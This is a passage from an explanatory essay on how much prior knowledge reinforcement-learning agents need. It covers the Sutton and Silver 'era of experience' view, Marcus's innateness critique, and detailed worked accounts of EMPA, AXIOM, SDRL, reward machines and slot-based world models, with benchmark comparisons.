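Their example of going beyond human data is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This supports learning from experience, but it also shows that an agent can start from human knowledge and still go well beyond it. Human knowledge seems more likely to limit an agent that can only imitate people, or one whose later learning can't revise what people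 built in.

### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) called such claims overstated and argued that AI researchers need to pay more attention to innate knowledge.

AlphaGo Zero had a good deal built in. DeepMind's list of the domain knowledge it used, quoted in Towards AI's *What Is Innateness and Does It Matter for Artificial Intelligence?*, begins with perfect knowledge of the rules during tree search. The network's design also matched the grid of the board, and the program was built to use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change who is winning. A square board has four rotations, each with a mirror image, so one position could supply up to eight training examples. Programmers also wrote the tree search itself, rather than having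 the program learn it.

Later versions had less built in. AlphaZero stopped using the Go board's symmetries, which chess and shogi don't share, and MuZero learned its own model for looking ahead. Both still used tree search, and MuZero still received a list of the legal moves in the current position.

Because tree search is built in, the claim of a blank slate is false, but this is less of a problem for Sutton, who names search as one of the two general methods that designers should build in. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) also accept that some knowledge must precede learning. Their example is a newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. They expect learned knowledge to matter more in richer environments and longer lives, because no agent can store in advance everything it might need. The remaining disagreement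 is about how much to build in and of what kind.

### Is reward enough?

AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Silver and colleagues proposed that agents in richer environments would develop perception, language, social skills and even general intelligence in the same way. They imagined an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company, although none of these is a separate goal.

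Their broader claim, that intelligence can be understood as a means of getting reward, does not specify how to build an agent. They also conjecture that powerful agents will in practice develop intelligence by trial and error in a complex environment. They do not guarantee sample efficiency, and they say that the speed of learning will depend partly on inductive biases. In the 20-position lock, for example, the reward defines the goal perfectly but gives an agent that acts at random almost no help in reaching it.

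*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects that intelligence has to balance conflicting aims, which a single number may not capture. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that a reward can be a weighted combination of several objectives. That works in many cases, but it can fail. Suppose an agent must choose between no treatment, a mild drug and a strong one, and its reward is benefit − w × harm:

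| Choice | Benefit | Harm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild drug | 4 | 5 | 4 − 5w |
| Strong drug | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

The mild drug beats no treatment only if w is below 0.8, and it beats the strong drug only if w is above 1.2. No value of w meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses the mild drug, but a doctor who wants the most benefit with harm no higher than 5 would. The designer can fix this by adding a large penalty for harm above 5, but only if they know the limit in advance. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which reward can express a goal, and it neither simply confirms nor refutes the idea that reward can express all goals.

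*Scalar reward is not enough* also argues that even if a single reward number could produce general intelligence, relying on it would make harmful outcomes much more likely.

### When experience is slow or dangerous

AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second. If a robot took one minute per attempt, 4.9 million attempts would take more than nine years. Sometimes even one bad attempt would do too much damage. Physics World reports an example from the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who said an agent could in principle learn to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but a mistake would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe.

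Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained in simulators did not advance to open-ended problems in the real world. They propose agents that learn continuously for months or years, take their rewards from measurements such as heart rate or exam results, and plan with world models. A health assistant, for instance, could use its world model to predict how a recommendation would affect someone's sleep before making it, though it would still need real experience to learn that model.

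In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton note that drug trials take time no matter how good the agent is. They see this delay as a possible safety benefit, since it may slow AI self-improvement. But it also limits how far learning from experience can replace prior knowledge in medicine.

Training in a simulator is another option, but then someone has to build knowledge of the real world into it. Sutton and the researcher Khurram Javed doubt that this can be enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so agents have to keep learning while they are in use. They call this the big world hypothesis.

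### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton doesn't think today's deep learning is good enough for learning from experience. When he and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, he called current methods "weak and inefficient" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

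*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes an agent that plans with a world model and keeps creating new abstractions from its experience. The agent also learns a separate learning rate for each weight, whereas the designer of a basic Q-learner chooses one rate for all of them. Sutton therefore wants the agent to have structure, but he wants it to find that structure itself rather than have it built in.

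Silver is relying on more computing power. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Huang and Lin, writing as investors in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say its system will discover all its knowledge from its own experience, without pre-training. That would be a much stricter test than AlphaProof, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark from Ineffable after its computing cluster came online in June 2026.

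### A low priority for interpretability

Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His advice is about what to build into agents, and his essay doesn't discuss inspecting trained ones. But if he is right, there may be no short, complete description of what a capable agent knows.

Silver and Sutton discuss interpretability in only one sentence, saying that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They expect and want agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, which would make the agents somewhat harder to read. They call for more safety research but don't propose a way to read such agents.

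Their main safeguard is to correct the agent's goals through feedback. If an agent pursued a harmful goal, signs of human concern would change its reward, although they accept that this can't guarantee perfect alignment. People would have to notice the problem from the agent's behaviour, which would be too late in a case like the collider, where the first mistake does the damage.

People can still learn a good deal from watching these agents. AlphaZero often gives up pieces for a long-term advantage, and Silver told Communications of the ACM that its play has encouraged chess players to rely less on counting material. Its games show what it tends to do, but researchers had to look inside its network to find out which chess concepts it had learned.

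## The case for building in objects, causes and rules

Sutton would leave ideas about objects and space out of an agent's design, but Lake and colleagues argue for building them in, at least in machines meant to learn as people do. In their view, people learn new games quickly because they already have knowledge to draw on.

People bring intuitive physics to a new game, such as the idea of solid, lasting objects, which even infants have. They also bring intuitive psychology, the understanding that others have goals. A child who watches an expert play a video game can tell that the character is trying to reach some things and avoid others, and so which objects are good or bad. People use this knowledge to build a causal model of the game, an account of what causes what, which they plan with.

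### The Frostbite challenge

Their main example is the Atari game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, then has to enter it before time runs out. A floe adds a piece to the igloo only if it is white when the player lands on it, and landing turns it blue. Fish are worth extra points, while bears, geese and the water are deadly.

After a full training run of 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10% as much as the human reference player. An improved version eventually reached 83%, but it was at 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two hours. Random play gets about 1.5%. Two of the researchers, Ullman and Tenenbaum, watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game themselves. Within 20 minutes they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in single sessions, against the reference player's average of 4,335. The test was informal, its two players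 had a stake in the result, and it compared single sessions with an average over 30, but it still shows that people can learn the game in minutes.

Agents such as BBF have since narrowed the gap in learning speed. Lake and colleagues also pointed to a gap in flexibility. Someone who understands Frostbite, they noted, could immediately switch to other goals, such as dying as quickly as possible, touching every floe exactly once, or beating a friend by only a few points. As with the moved prize in the column game, a Q-learner would need retraining, while an agent with an accurate world model could use it to plan for the new goal.

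A reviewer objected that comparing people with DQN is unfair because people have years of experience with similar problems and DQN has none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They argued that researchers should ask what form people's prior knowledge takes and how to give it to a machine. They accept that future neural networks might have such knowledge built in or might learn it from related tasks, so their answer doesn't settle whether building it in is better than learning it.

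### EMPA's language for games

EMPA, the "Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent", has much of this knowledge built in. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) describe it as an example of theory-based reinforcement learning in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. The agent learns a theory, which is a causal, rule-like model of objects and their interactions, and uses it to explore and plan. Tenenbaum and Gershman, two of the four researchers who made the Frostbite argument, also worked on EMPA. MIT lists a journal version from May 2026, *Human-level learning of complex novel tasks as theory-based modelling, exploration and planning*.

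EMPA writes its theories in part of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a small programming language for simple games on a grid. A description has three parts:

- **Object classes.** Each class has a way of moving. It may stay still, move at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid something.
- **Interaction rules.** These give the effect when an object of one class touches an object of another. EMPA considers 14 effects, including destroying, teleporting and picking up. A rule can depend on what the avatar, the player's character, is carrying.
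- **End conditions.** The player wins or loses when the number of objects in some class falls to zero.

A theory of a simple game with a key and a door might contain these rules:

- If the avatar touches yellow, it picks yellow up.
- If the avatar touches green while carrying at least one yellow, green disappears.
- If the avatar touches black, it dies.
- The player wins when no green is left.

Even this small language allows more than 3.6 × 10^37 descriptions of games with ten classes of object.

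### Scoring theories against what happened

EMPA compares theories using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here θ is a theory, s the sequence of game states so far, and a the agent's actions. The term on the left is the probability of the theory given what has happened. The first term on the right is the probability of those states if the theory were true, and p(θ) is the theory's probability before any play. EMPA starts with the same p(θ) for every theory, so one theory becomes more probable than another only by predicting the states better. It scores object movements, collisions and endings separately, so it doesn't have to compare whole games.

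Suppose a blue block moves one cell to the right on each of three steps. If blue blocks always move right at that speed, the probability of this is 1. If they move at random, with five equally likely outcomes per step (four directions or staying put), it is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/125. The three moves are therefore 125 times as probable under the first theory as under the second.

For collisions, a theory gets a probability close to 1 if its rules explain every event and predict none that didn't happen. Otherwise it gets a very small probability, ε. EMPA assumes that the same collision always has the same effect and that all objects in a class behave alike, so it can learn a rule from a single collision. If a later collision breaks the rule, EMPA adds the simplest condition that explains the difference. For example, if the avatar can't get through a door at first but later does so while carrying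 a key, EMPA adds the condition that the avatar needs a key to get through.

### Exploring by touching things

One collision can reveal a rule for a whole pair of classes, so EMPA explores by bringing together objects from classes it hasn't yet seen touch. Ten classes form 45 pairs of different classes, so as few as 45 collisions could be enough to learn a rule for each pair. When the avatar picks something up, EMPA tries its contacts again, because the results may have changed. If it learns that objects of some class can disappear, it also tries to remove them all to see whether that ends the game.

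This resembles how the systematic agent opened the 20-position lock, by trying each action once. But EMPA keeps records on kinds of object instead of single positions, so what it learns from one black block applies to every black block on every level.

### Planning with subgoals

EMPA chooses its actions by using its most probable theory to simulate possible futures and searching through them. Most of these futures contain no reward, so the planner also gives credit for partial progress.

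Suppose the theory is that the player wins by collecting every diamond. If n diamonds are left and the nearest is d cells away, the planner's formulas give an imagined state this value:

100 / n − d / n²

The first term rewards reaching subgoals, which here means collecting diamonds. The second, which Tsividis and colleagues call a goal gradient, rewards moving closer to the next diamond. With two diamonds left and the nearest six cells away, the value is 50 − 1.5 = 48.5. Moving one cell closer raises it to 48.75. If the avatar collects that diamond and the last one is ten cells away, the value rises to 100 − 10 = 90. The search expands the most valuable states first and skips those that contain nothing new.

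The designers wrote the formulas and chose the weight of 100, and both stay the same in every game. The learned theory determines which objects count as diamonds.

EMPA searches further ahead when the game is predictable and less far when it is changing quickly. It plans again if the avatar isn't where the theory predicted, or if a dangerous object nearby has moved unexpectedly.

### Ninety games and 300 people

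Tsividis and colleagues started with 27 games, 17 of them from a game-playing competition, and created variants by changing their objects or rules, for a total of 90 games. Each has four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts. They recruited 300 people to play six games each, which gave every game 20 players. As in one of Dubey and colleagues' altered games, players could not recognise a key or an enemy by its looks, because every object appeared as a plain coloured block. They knew only which keyboard keys to press and that they should work out the rules.

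The efficiency measure combines how much of a game the player completes with how fast:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

Someone who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. An agent that finishes two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,560 times less.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation of action values, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average.

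In Bait, for instance, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and didn't complete the others within a million. In Butterflies, Double DQN completed four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but never completed the fifth, where its policy failed because the obstacles were slightly different.

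A factor of ten in either direction is a generous definition of matching people. EMPA did better than people on roughly two-thirds of the games and worse on the rest, and in two games, Sokoban and a version of Boulderdash, fewer than three of its ten runs scored above zero. It also had more time to choose its moves, because the games waited for EMPA but ran in real time for people, and it had up to 24 hours of computation per game. EMPA needed about as few actions as people did, but that count doesn't measure how much thinking went into each action.

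The deep agents' results partly reflect how they explore. People usually finished within 1,000 steps, when Double DQN and Rainbow were still acting mostly at random. Tsividis and colleagues tried reducing Double DQN's random actions sooner, but spreading the reduction over 100,000 steps worked best. They used both agents only to measure the gap with human learning and didn't present either as a serious model of it.

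Like people, EMPA touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while Double DQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them. But EMPA still has to touch a deadly object to learn that it kills, so it couldn't safely explore something like the Large Hadron Collider.

### Removing parts of EMPA

Tsividis and colleagues removed some parts of EMPA in turn to find out which mattered. When they replaced its exploration method with ε-greedy exploration, EMPA failed badly in games where the player has to do several things in order before finding out how to win. Without subgoals, goal gradients or the rule for skipping familiar states, the planner often couldn't win even one level of certain games. Some of these reduced versions failed about as often as Double DQN.

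All the reduced versions kept EMPA's explicit theory, so readable rules alone were not enough for fast learning. The agent also needed to explore and plan in ways that made good use of them. The experiments don't show how much the game language itself contributed, because no version combined EMPA's exploration and planning with a different kind of model, such as a neural network.

### What EMPA knows before it starts

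EMPA begins each game with a good deal of information. Its input is a list of objects, their locations and the interactions between them, whereas Double DQN works from pixels. Tsividis and colleagues also told EMPA which object was the avatar, what kind of avatar it was, what it could shoot, and which objects were walls. They argue that EMPA could infer these facts with more computation, and that evidence about walls builds up very quickly because there are many of them and they never move. This seems plausible for the walls and the avatar, but getting objects from pixels is a separate problem that EMPA doesn't address.

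A more serious limitation is that EMPA's language closely fits the test. The competition games were written in VGDL, and EMPA searches for its theories in a subset of the same language, so the correct theory was usually among its hypotheses from the start. Tsividis and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that match its hypotheses less closely. They hope that richer languages will extend it to three-dimensional environments and eventually the real world.

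Some mismatches would be hard for EMPA to recover from. If a chest contained a coin at random half the time, EMPA would look for a condition to explain the difference, although there is none, because it assumes that identical collisions have identical effects. Tsividis and colleagues suggest extending the model to learn about chance and about subtypes within a class. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, which describes a 2026 successor that gets its theories from a language model, identifies two other problems: EMPA's inference is slow, and VGDL can express only rules about collisions between two objects, which makes it difficult to go beyond simple Atari-style games.

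EMPA also can't learn by watching or reading, although two minutes of video helped the Frostbite players. *Language and Experience* (2025) addresses this problem with a model of social learning, using ten games written in VGDL.

Tsividis and colleagues say that agents with less built-in structure might perform similarly, and they leave open how much of this knowledge a machine could learn from experience alone.

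### EMPA against newer agents

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared EMPA with stronger alternatives, using 12 games written in VGDL and data from 32 people who had played them in a brain scanner. The alternatives included a carefully tuned Double DQN, EfficientZero V2 and eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer.

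For each agent, they compared the number of steps before the first win on a level with the number people needed. They expressed the difference between the two distributions on a logarithmic scale, where 0 would mean that the distributions were identical:

| Agent | Difference from people |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model | 0.28 |
| EMPA | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, the furthest reasoning model | 0.65 |
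| Double DQN | 3.07 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 |

The result supports the claim by EMPA's designers that it learns quickly, since even EfficientZero V2, the best agent on Atari 100k, needed far more experience. Once EMPA had won a level, it needed about as many steps as people to win it again, with a median of 34 compared with 32 for people. EMPA was less reliable overall, solving 64% of its levels while people solved 75% of theirs, though the percentages aren't strictly comparable because people had only 60 seconds per level.

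Seven of the eight reasoning models were closer than EMPA to people in the number of steps they took to reach a first win. Like EMPA, they received the positions of coloured objects instead of pixels, and their instructions included general hints about grid games. They had no hand-written list of possible game rules and no training on the individual games, but they had prior experience from a vast amount of other data. Building a theory language into an agent is therefore only one way to learn these games quickly. However, the reasoning models' success varied widely, from 11% to 65% of levels solved.

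### AXIOM: finding objects in pixels

AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) starts from pixels, so it has to find the objects itself. It uses four mixture models and no neural networks. A mixture model treats data as coming from several sources, called components, and estimates which component produced each piece of data.

1. **The slot mixture model** finds objects. It describes every pixel by its colour and position and assigns it to one component, which stands for an object. The component's centre gives the object's position and colour, and its spread gives the object's size.
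2. **The identity mixture model** sorts objects into types by colour and shape. What AXIOM learns about one object then applies to others of the same type.
3. **The transition mixture model** holds a set of simple motions that all objects share, such as falling or sliding. Each motion is a linear equation. For a ball moving freely, the next position is the current position plus the velocity, and in a simple bounce the velocity changes sign.
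4. **The recurrent mixture model** predicts which of these motions comes next and what reward follows. It uses the object's own state and type, the distance to the nearest other object, that object's type, and the agent's action.

In Pong, for example, the first model would find the ball and the paddle, and the second would give them different types. The third would contain the motions "fly straight" and "bounce", and the fourth would learn that a ball switches from flying straight to bouncing when it is close to a paddle.

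### Adding and merging components

AXIOM doesn't know in advance how many objects, types or motions a game has. It starts small and adds components as it plays. For each new piece of data, it checks how well every existing component predicts it. It creates a new component if the best prediction falls below this threshold:

threshold = α × (probability of the data under an empty component)

If an empty component would give the data a probability of 0.001 and α is 0.1, AXIOM adds a component only when every existing one gives the data a probability below 0.0001. A smaller α lowers this threshold, so AXIOM adds components less readily. Each model also has a maximum size.

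This lets AXIOM learn from a single event, but it would leave the fourth model with a long list of special cases. Every 500 frames, AXIOM therefore tries merging pairs of that model's components. It generates imaginary data from the model and keeps a merger only if it improves a measure of how well the model predicts rewards and motions. Suppose the ball has hit the bottom of the screen in three places and AXIOM lost a point each time. Merging these three cases can produce a general rule that AXIOM loses a point wherever the ball hits the bottom edge, including places it has never hit.

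To plan, AXIOM imagines many possible sequences of actions and scores each one by adding its expected utility and information gain over the coming steps. Expected utility is higher when good rewards are more likely, and information gain measures how much the agent expects to learn about the fourth model. This way of scoring comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts both to get what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty.

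### Results after 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games that they created with help from a language model. Each agent gets 10,000 steps per game, a tenth of the experience allowed in Atari 100k. The table gives the total reward over those steps, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM with hand-set distance | AXIOM without information gain |
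|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −76 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 34 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 209 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 192 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 | −43 |

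In Heins and colleagues' results, AXIOM had a higher average reward than both DreamerV3 and BBF in six games and tied for the highest in Aviate and Jump, but it came last in Cross and Drive. Its deficits against DreamerV3 in Cross and BBF in Drive are too large to be due to chance, given the variation between runs. These results don't support the paper's claim that AXIOM's average reward was higher than or on par with both rivals' in every game.

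The claim does hold for a version of AXIOM in which the designers set the distance at which objects interact, instead of letting the agent learn it. That version beat BBF and DreamerV3 in all ten games, but the designers had to tune the distance separately for each game, so their work replaced some of the agent's experience.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that removing information gain raised the average reward in eight of the ten games, although some of the differences are small. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity can lead the agent into situations that are informative but reduce its reward. EMPA, by contrast, did much worse without its special exploration. The difference may be due to the games. Many of EMPA's require the player to discover a long sequence of steps, while Heins and colleagues designed Gameworld so that success wouldn't depend on difficult exploration.

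Merging mattered most in games where the agent had to generalise across the screen. Without merging, AXIOM's reward fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, but rose from −68 to −34 in Cross.

BBF and DreamerV3 do learn the games with more steps. The results therefore show that AXIOM has an advantage early in learning in most of these games, but not which agent would be best in the long run.

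AXIOM is also smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers) depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating AXIOM's models took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF, but AXIOM spent another 252 to 534 milliseconds per step on planning, which BBF doesn't do. At these speeds, 10,000 steps take AXIOM 45 to 92 minutes, while BBF's updates take about 23.

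### Changing colours and shapes

Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would be devastating for DQN unless it was retrained. Heins and colleagues ran a similar test on AXIOM, changing the colour or shape of every object after 5,000 steps.

In Explode, AXIOM coped well with new shapes because it could still recognise each object's type. When the colours changed, it treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its performance dropped slightly before recovering.

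AXIOM's explicit structure made this problem easy to fix. Heins and colleagues adjusted it to account for the possibility that colours might change, so it identified objects by shape alone and applied what it had already learned about them. A neural network policy usually has no separate rule for identifying objects by colour, so people can't change this assumption as directly. However, the fix required a person to know what kind of change to expect.

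The structure also lets people see some of what AXIOM has learned. For the game Impact, in which the player must keep a ball from getting past, Heins and colleagues plotted where the model predicted rewards and penalties. A cluster of predicted penalties lay along the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball.

### Games that suit the agent

Gameworld fits AXIOM about as well as VGDL fits EMPA. Gameworld's objects have a single colour, move along continuous paths and interact only occasionally, as AXIOM assumes. Heins and colleagues say they kept the graphics simple to test how AXIOM learns the way objects move and interact, without requiring a complex method for finding them. That is reasonable for studying learning, but AXIOM has been shown to find objects only where they are easy to find. A patterned object, or one that shares its colour with the background, would be harder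 to find for a model that groups pixels by colour and position.

AXIOM also contains more specific assumptions. In all the experiments, the model gave each object on the screen a 1% chance per frame of disappearing and no chance of coming back afterwards. Infants, in contrast, expect objects to go on existing when they are out of sight. AXIOM's assumption would work poorly in a game where objects pass behind each other.

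Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions rather than having the agent discover them. They want future versions to infer such assumptions from data, which they expect would let the approach handle Atari and Minecraft. If that worked, prior experience would replace some of the designer's work.

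## Agents that combine neural learning with planners, modules or object slots

EMPA and AXIOM learn how a game works without neural networks. Other agents use neural learning for what is hard to write down, such as how to time a jump, and have explicit structure only where their designers expect it to help.

### Four ways to divide a problem

Mohan and colleagues sort such methods by how far they break a problem into parts. They describe four positions on a spectrum, which a game with a key and a locked door can illustrate:

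- Latent: a network compresses the whole screen into one internal code, as DreamerV3's world model does.
- Factored: the agent keeps separate variables, such as the player's position and whether the door is open, much like the machine with ten switches.
- Relational: the agent also represents how things are related, for example that the player is touching the key.
- Modular: separate policies or models handle separate parts of the problem, such as fetching the key and opening the door.

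Reward machines and planners with learned skills are both modular because they divide a task into stages. World models with object slots are mainly relational.

### A planner that chooses among learned skills

In the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs down to fetch a key for 100 points, then climbs back up and opens a door for 300 more. Even perfect play takes over 200 actions, and DQN often scores zero. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combined deep Q-learning with a symbolic planner, a program that works out plans from written rules.

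They named six locations: the middle platform, the lower right ladder, the lower left ladder, the key, the right door and a spot to the left of a skull. Their rules say little more than that moving to a location puts the player there, that reaching the key means having it, and that the player can't fetch it twice. These give 13 subtasks, such as going from the lower left ladder to the key. The agent has three components:

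1. The planner puts subtasks together into a plan. It assumes that untried subtasks are valuable, so it keeps proposing new ones.
2. The controller trains a neural policy for each subtask. The policy gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right location and −1 for losing a life.
3. The meta-controller checks how often each policy succeeds. If a policy succeeds in less than 90% of its last 100 episodes, its subtask gets a penalty, and the planner looks for another route.

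Each subtask policy is a skill, also called an option, with a condition for starting and another for stopping. Sutton, who wants agents to find their own structure, helped introduce this format in 1999.

Skills make exploration easier by reducing the number of possible sequences. An agent that chose at random among the five other locations seven times would have 5^7 = 78,125 possible sequences, while one that chose between just two actions at each of 200 steps would have 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. Credit also has to be assigned across fewer actions, because each skill has its own reward and lasts about 30 actions on average.

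Over ten runs, SDRL found a plan for reaching the key after about 500,000 samples and consistently scored the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. The comparison agent, hDQN, also learns subtasks but has no symbolic planner, and couldn't reliably score 400 after 2.5 million samples. The two agents define their subtasks differently, and Lyu and colleagues think SDRL's were easier to learn, so the planner may not explain all of SDRL's advantage. They also wrote custom code to find the player, skull, ladders and platforms on the screen, which adds to the designer's work.

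A second experiment shows that some kinds of hand-written knowledge are riskier than others. A taxi on a small grid could earn 10 points for collecting a coupon and 50 for delivering a passenger, but the delivery reward then fell by 5 points at a time. Once it reached 15, the best plan was to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. SDRL switched to this plan, but an earlier planning agent kept delivering passengers because its designers had written delivery into its goal. Both agents also had rules about how the world worked, which did not cause this problem.

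### A task written as a small machine

People usually have to program an agent's reward, and the agent then sees only the resulting numbers. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, proposed showing the agent how the reward works. A reward machine describes a task as a set of stages, with events that move the agent from one stage to the next. For "fetch the key, then open the door", it looks like this:

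| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Player reaches the key | Has key | 0 |
| No key | Anything else | No key | 0 |
| Has key | Player reaches the door | Finished | 1 |
| Has key | Anything else | Has key | 0 |

A separate labelling function detects the events, for instance by checking whether the player is in the key's cell. The stage also serves as a memory. Together, the player's position and the stage determine whether reaching the door earns a reward, which the position alone does not, so ordinary Q-learning works again.

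The machine also lets the agent reuse experience. When the player steps into the door's cell without the key, the agent records a reward of 0, but it can also look up the reward for the same step in the "has key" stage, which is 1. It stores and learns from both records. With a learning rate of 1, the action value of stepping into the door with the key rises from 0 to 1, although the agent has never held the key. With γ = 0.9, the value of the move before that one can then rise to 0.9. The agent may therefore already know the way to the door when it first picks up the key.

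One environment step thus provides one record for every stage of the machine. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) calls the extra records counterfactual experiences. They work with Q-learning because it can learn from actions that its current policy would not have taken. They are accurate only if the world responds to the player's actions in the same way at every stage. For example, if the locked door blocks the way to another room, bumping into it without the key doesn't show what lies beyond.

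*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that is given the reward machine and learns a factored model of the environment. On small office grids, it needed about 100 times fewer samples than the best published alternatives, and in one case about 1,000 times fewer. These figures exclude the work of writing the reward machine. Reward machines also have only finitely many stages, so they can represent a task that requires collecting three keys but not one that requires counting without an upper limit.

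An agent can instead learn the machine from records of its own play, but most methods for doing this assume that the labelling function never makes mistakes. If a sensor misses the moment when the player picks up the key, the record will show the door opening without one, and the agent may learn a machine that leaves out the key. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, let the learner treat some records as doubtful. It looks for the machine with the lowest score:

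score = length of the machine's description + penalties for the records it fails to explain

Suppose a machine has length 10 and fails to explain one doubtful record, which adds a penalty of 3 for a score of 13. The agent chooses it over a machine of length 18 that explains every record, because a lower score is better. Agents that learned machines this way did about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than a neural network with memory.

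### Rules that fade during training

Structure can also guide an agent early on and then lose its influence. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) used rules learned on easy tasks to guide a DQN agent on harder ones. "Neurosymbolic" means the agent combines neural networks with explicit rules.

When the agent explores, it gives each action that the rules recommend a weight of ρ and every other action a weight of 1 − ρ. Veronese and colleagues set ρ to 0.8. If the rules recommend one of four moves, the weights are 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum gives the recommended move a probability of 0.57 instead of the usual 0.25.

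When the agent isn't exploring, it multiplies each action value by 1 + ε × weight, where ε is the current probability of exploring. At ε = 1, the factors in this example are 1.57 for the recommended move and 1.14 for the others. At ε = 0.1, they are 1.06 and 1.01, so the rules have little effect. The formula assumes positive values, because a larger factor would make a negative value even lower and put the recommended move at a disadvantage.

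The rules were incomplete. One task was to visit rooms A, B and C in order, but the rules came from a task with only A and B, so after the agent had visited B, following them still meant going to B. Even so, Veronese and colleagues found that their agent ended training with a higher average return than a plain DQN or a DQN with a reward machine, on both this task and one that involved delivering coffee and mail. The comparison covers only two tasks on one small grid, and the rules came from earlier training on the easier tasks, which gave the agent prior experience that the plain DQN lacked.

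### Sorting pixels into slots

A slot is a list of numbers meant to describe one object. Some neural world models replace their single code for the screen with a set of slots, and many use a method called slot attention to fill them:

1. The network scores how well each patch of the picture matches each slot.
2. It turns each patch's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots. With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12.
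3. It updates each slot using mainly the patches in which that slot has a large share.
4. It repeats these steps, typically three times.

The slots' shares of each patch must add up to 1, so one slot can take a larger share only if other slots take less. As a result, different slots tend to cover different parts of the picture, such as the ball, the paddle and the background. The network learns this division by reconstructing the picture from its slots, so nobody has to label the objects.

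*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in an agent called COMET. COMET starts each frame with the slots from the previous one, which helps each slot stay with the same object. The network that fills the slots trains on pictures from random play, which count as prior experience, and then stays fixed. For a task of lifting a block with a robot arm, it trained on 300,000 pictures, while reinforcement learning had a budget of 500,000 steps.

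### Predicting how slots interact

A world model with slots has to predict how objects affect each other. The ObjectZero agent, which Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built on EfficientZero V2, uses two small networks for this:

next slot i = node( slot i, action, sum over all j ≠ i of edge( slot i, slot j, action ) )

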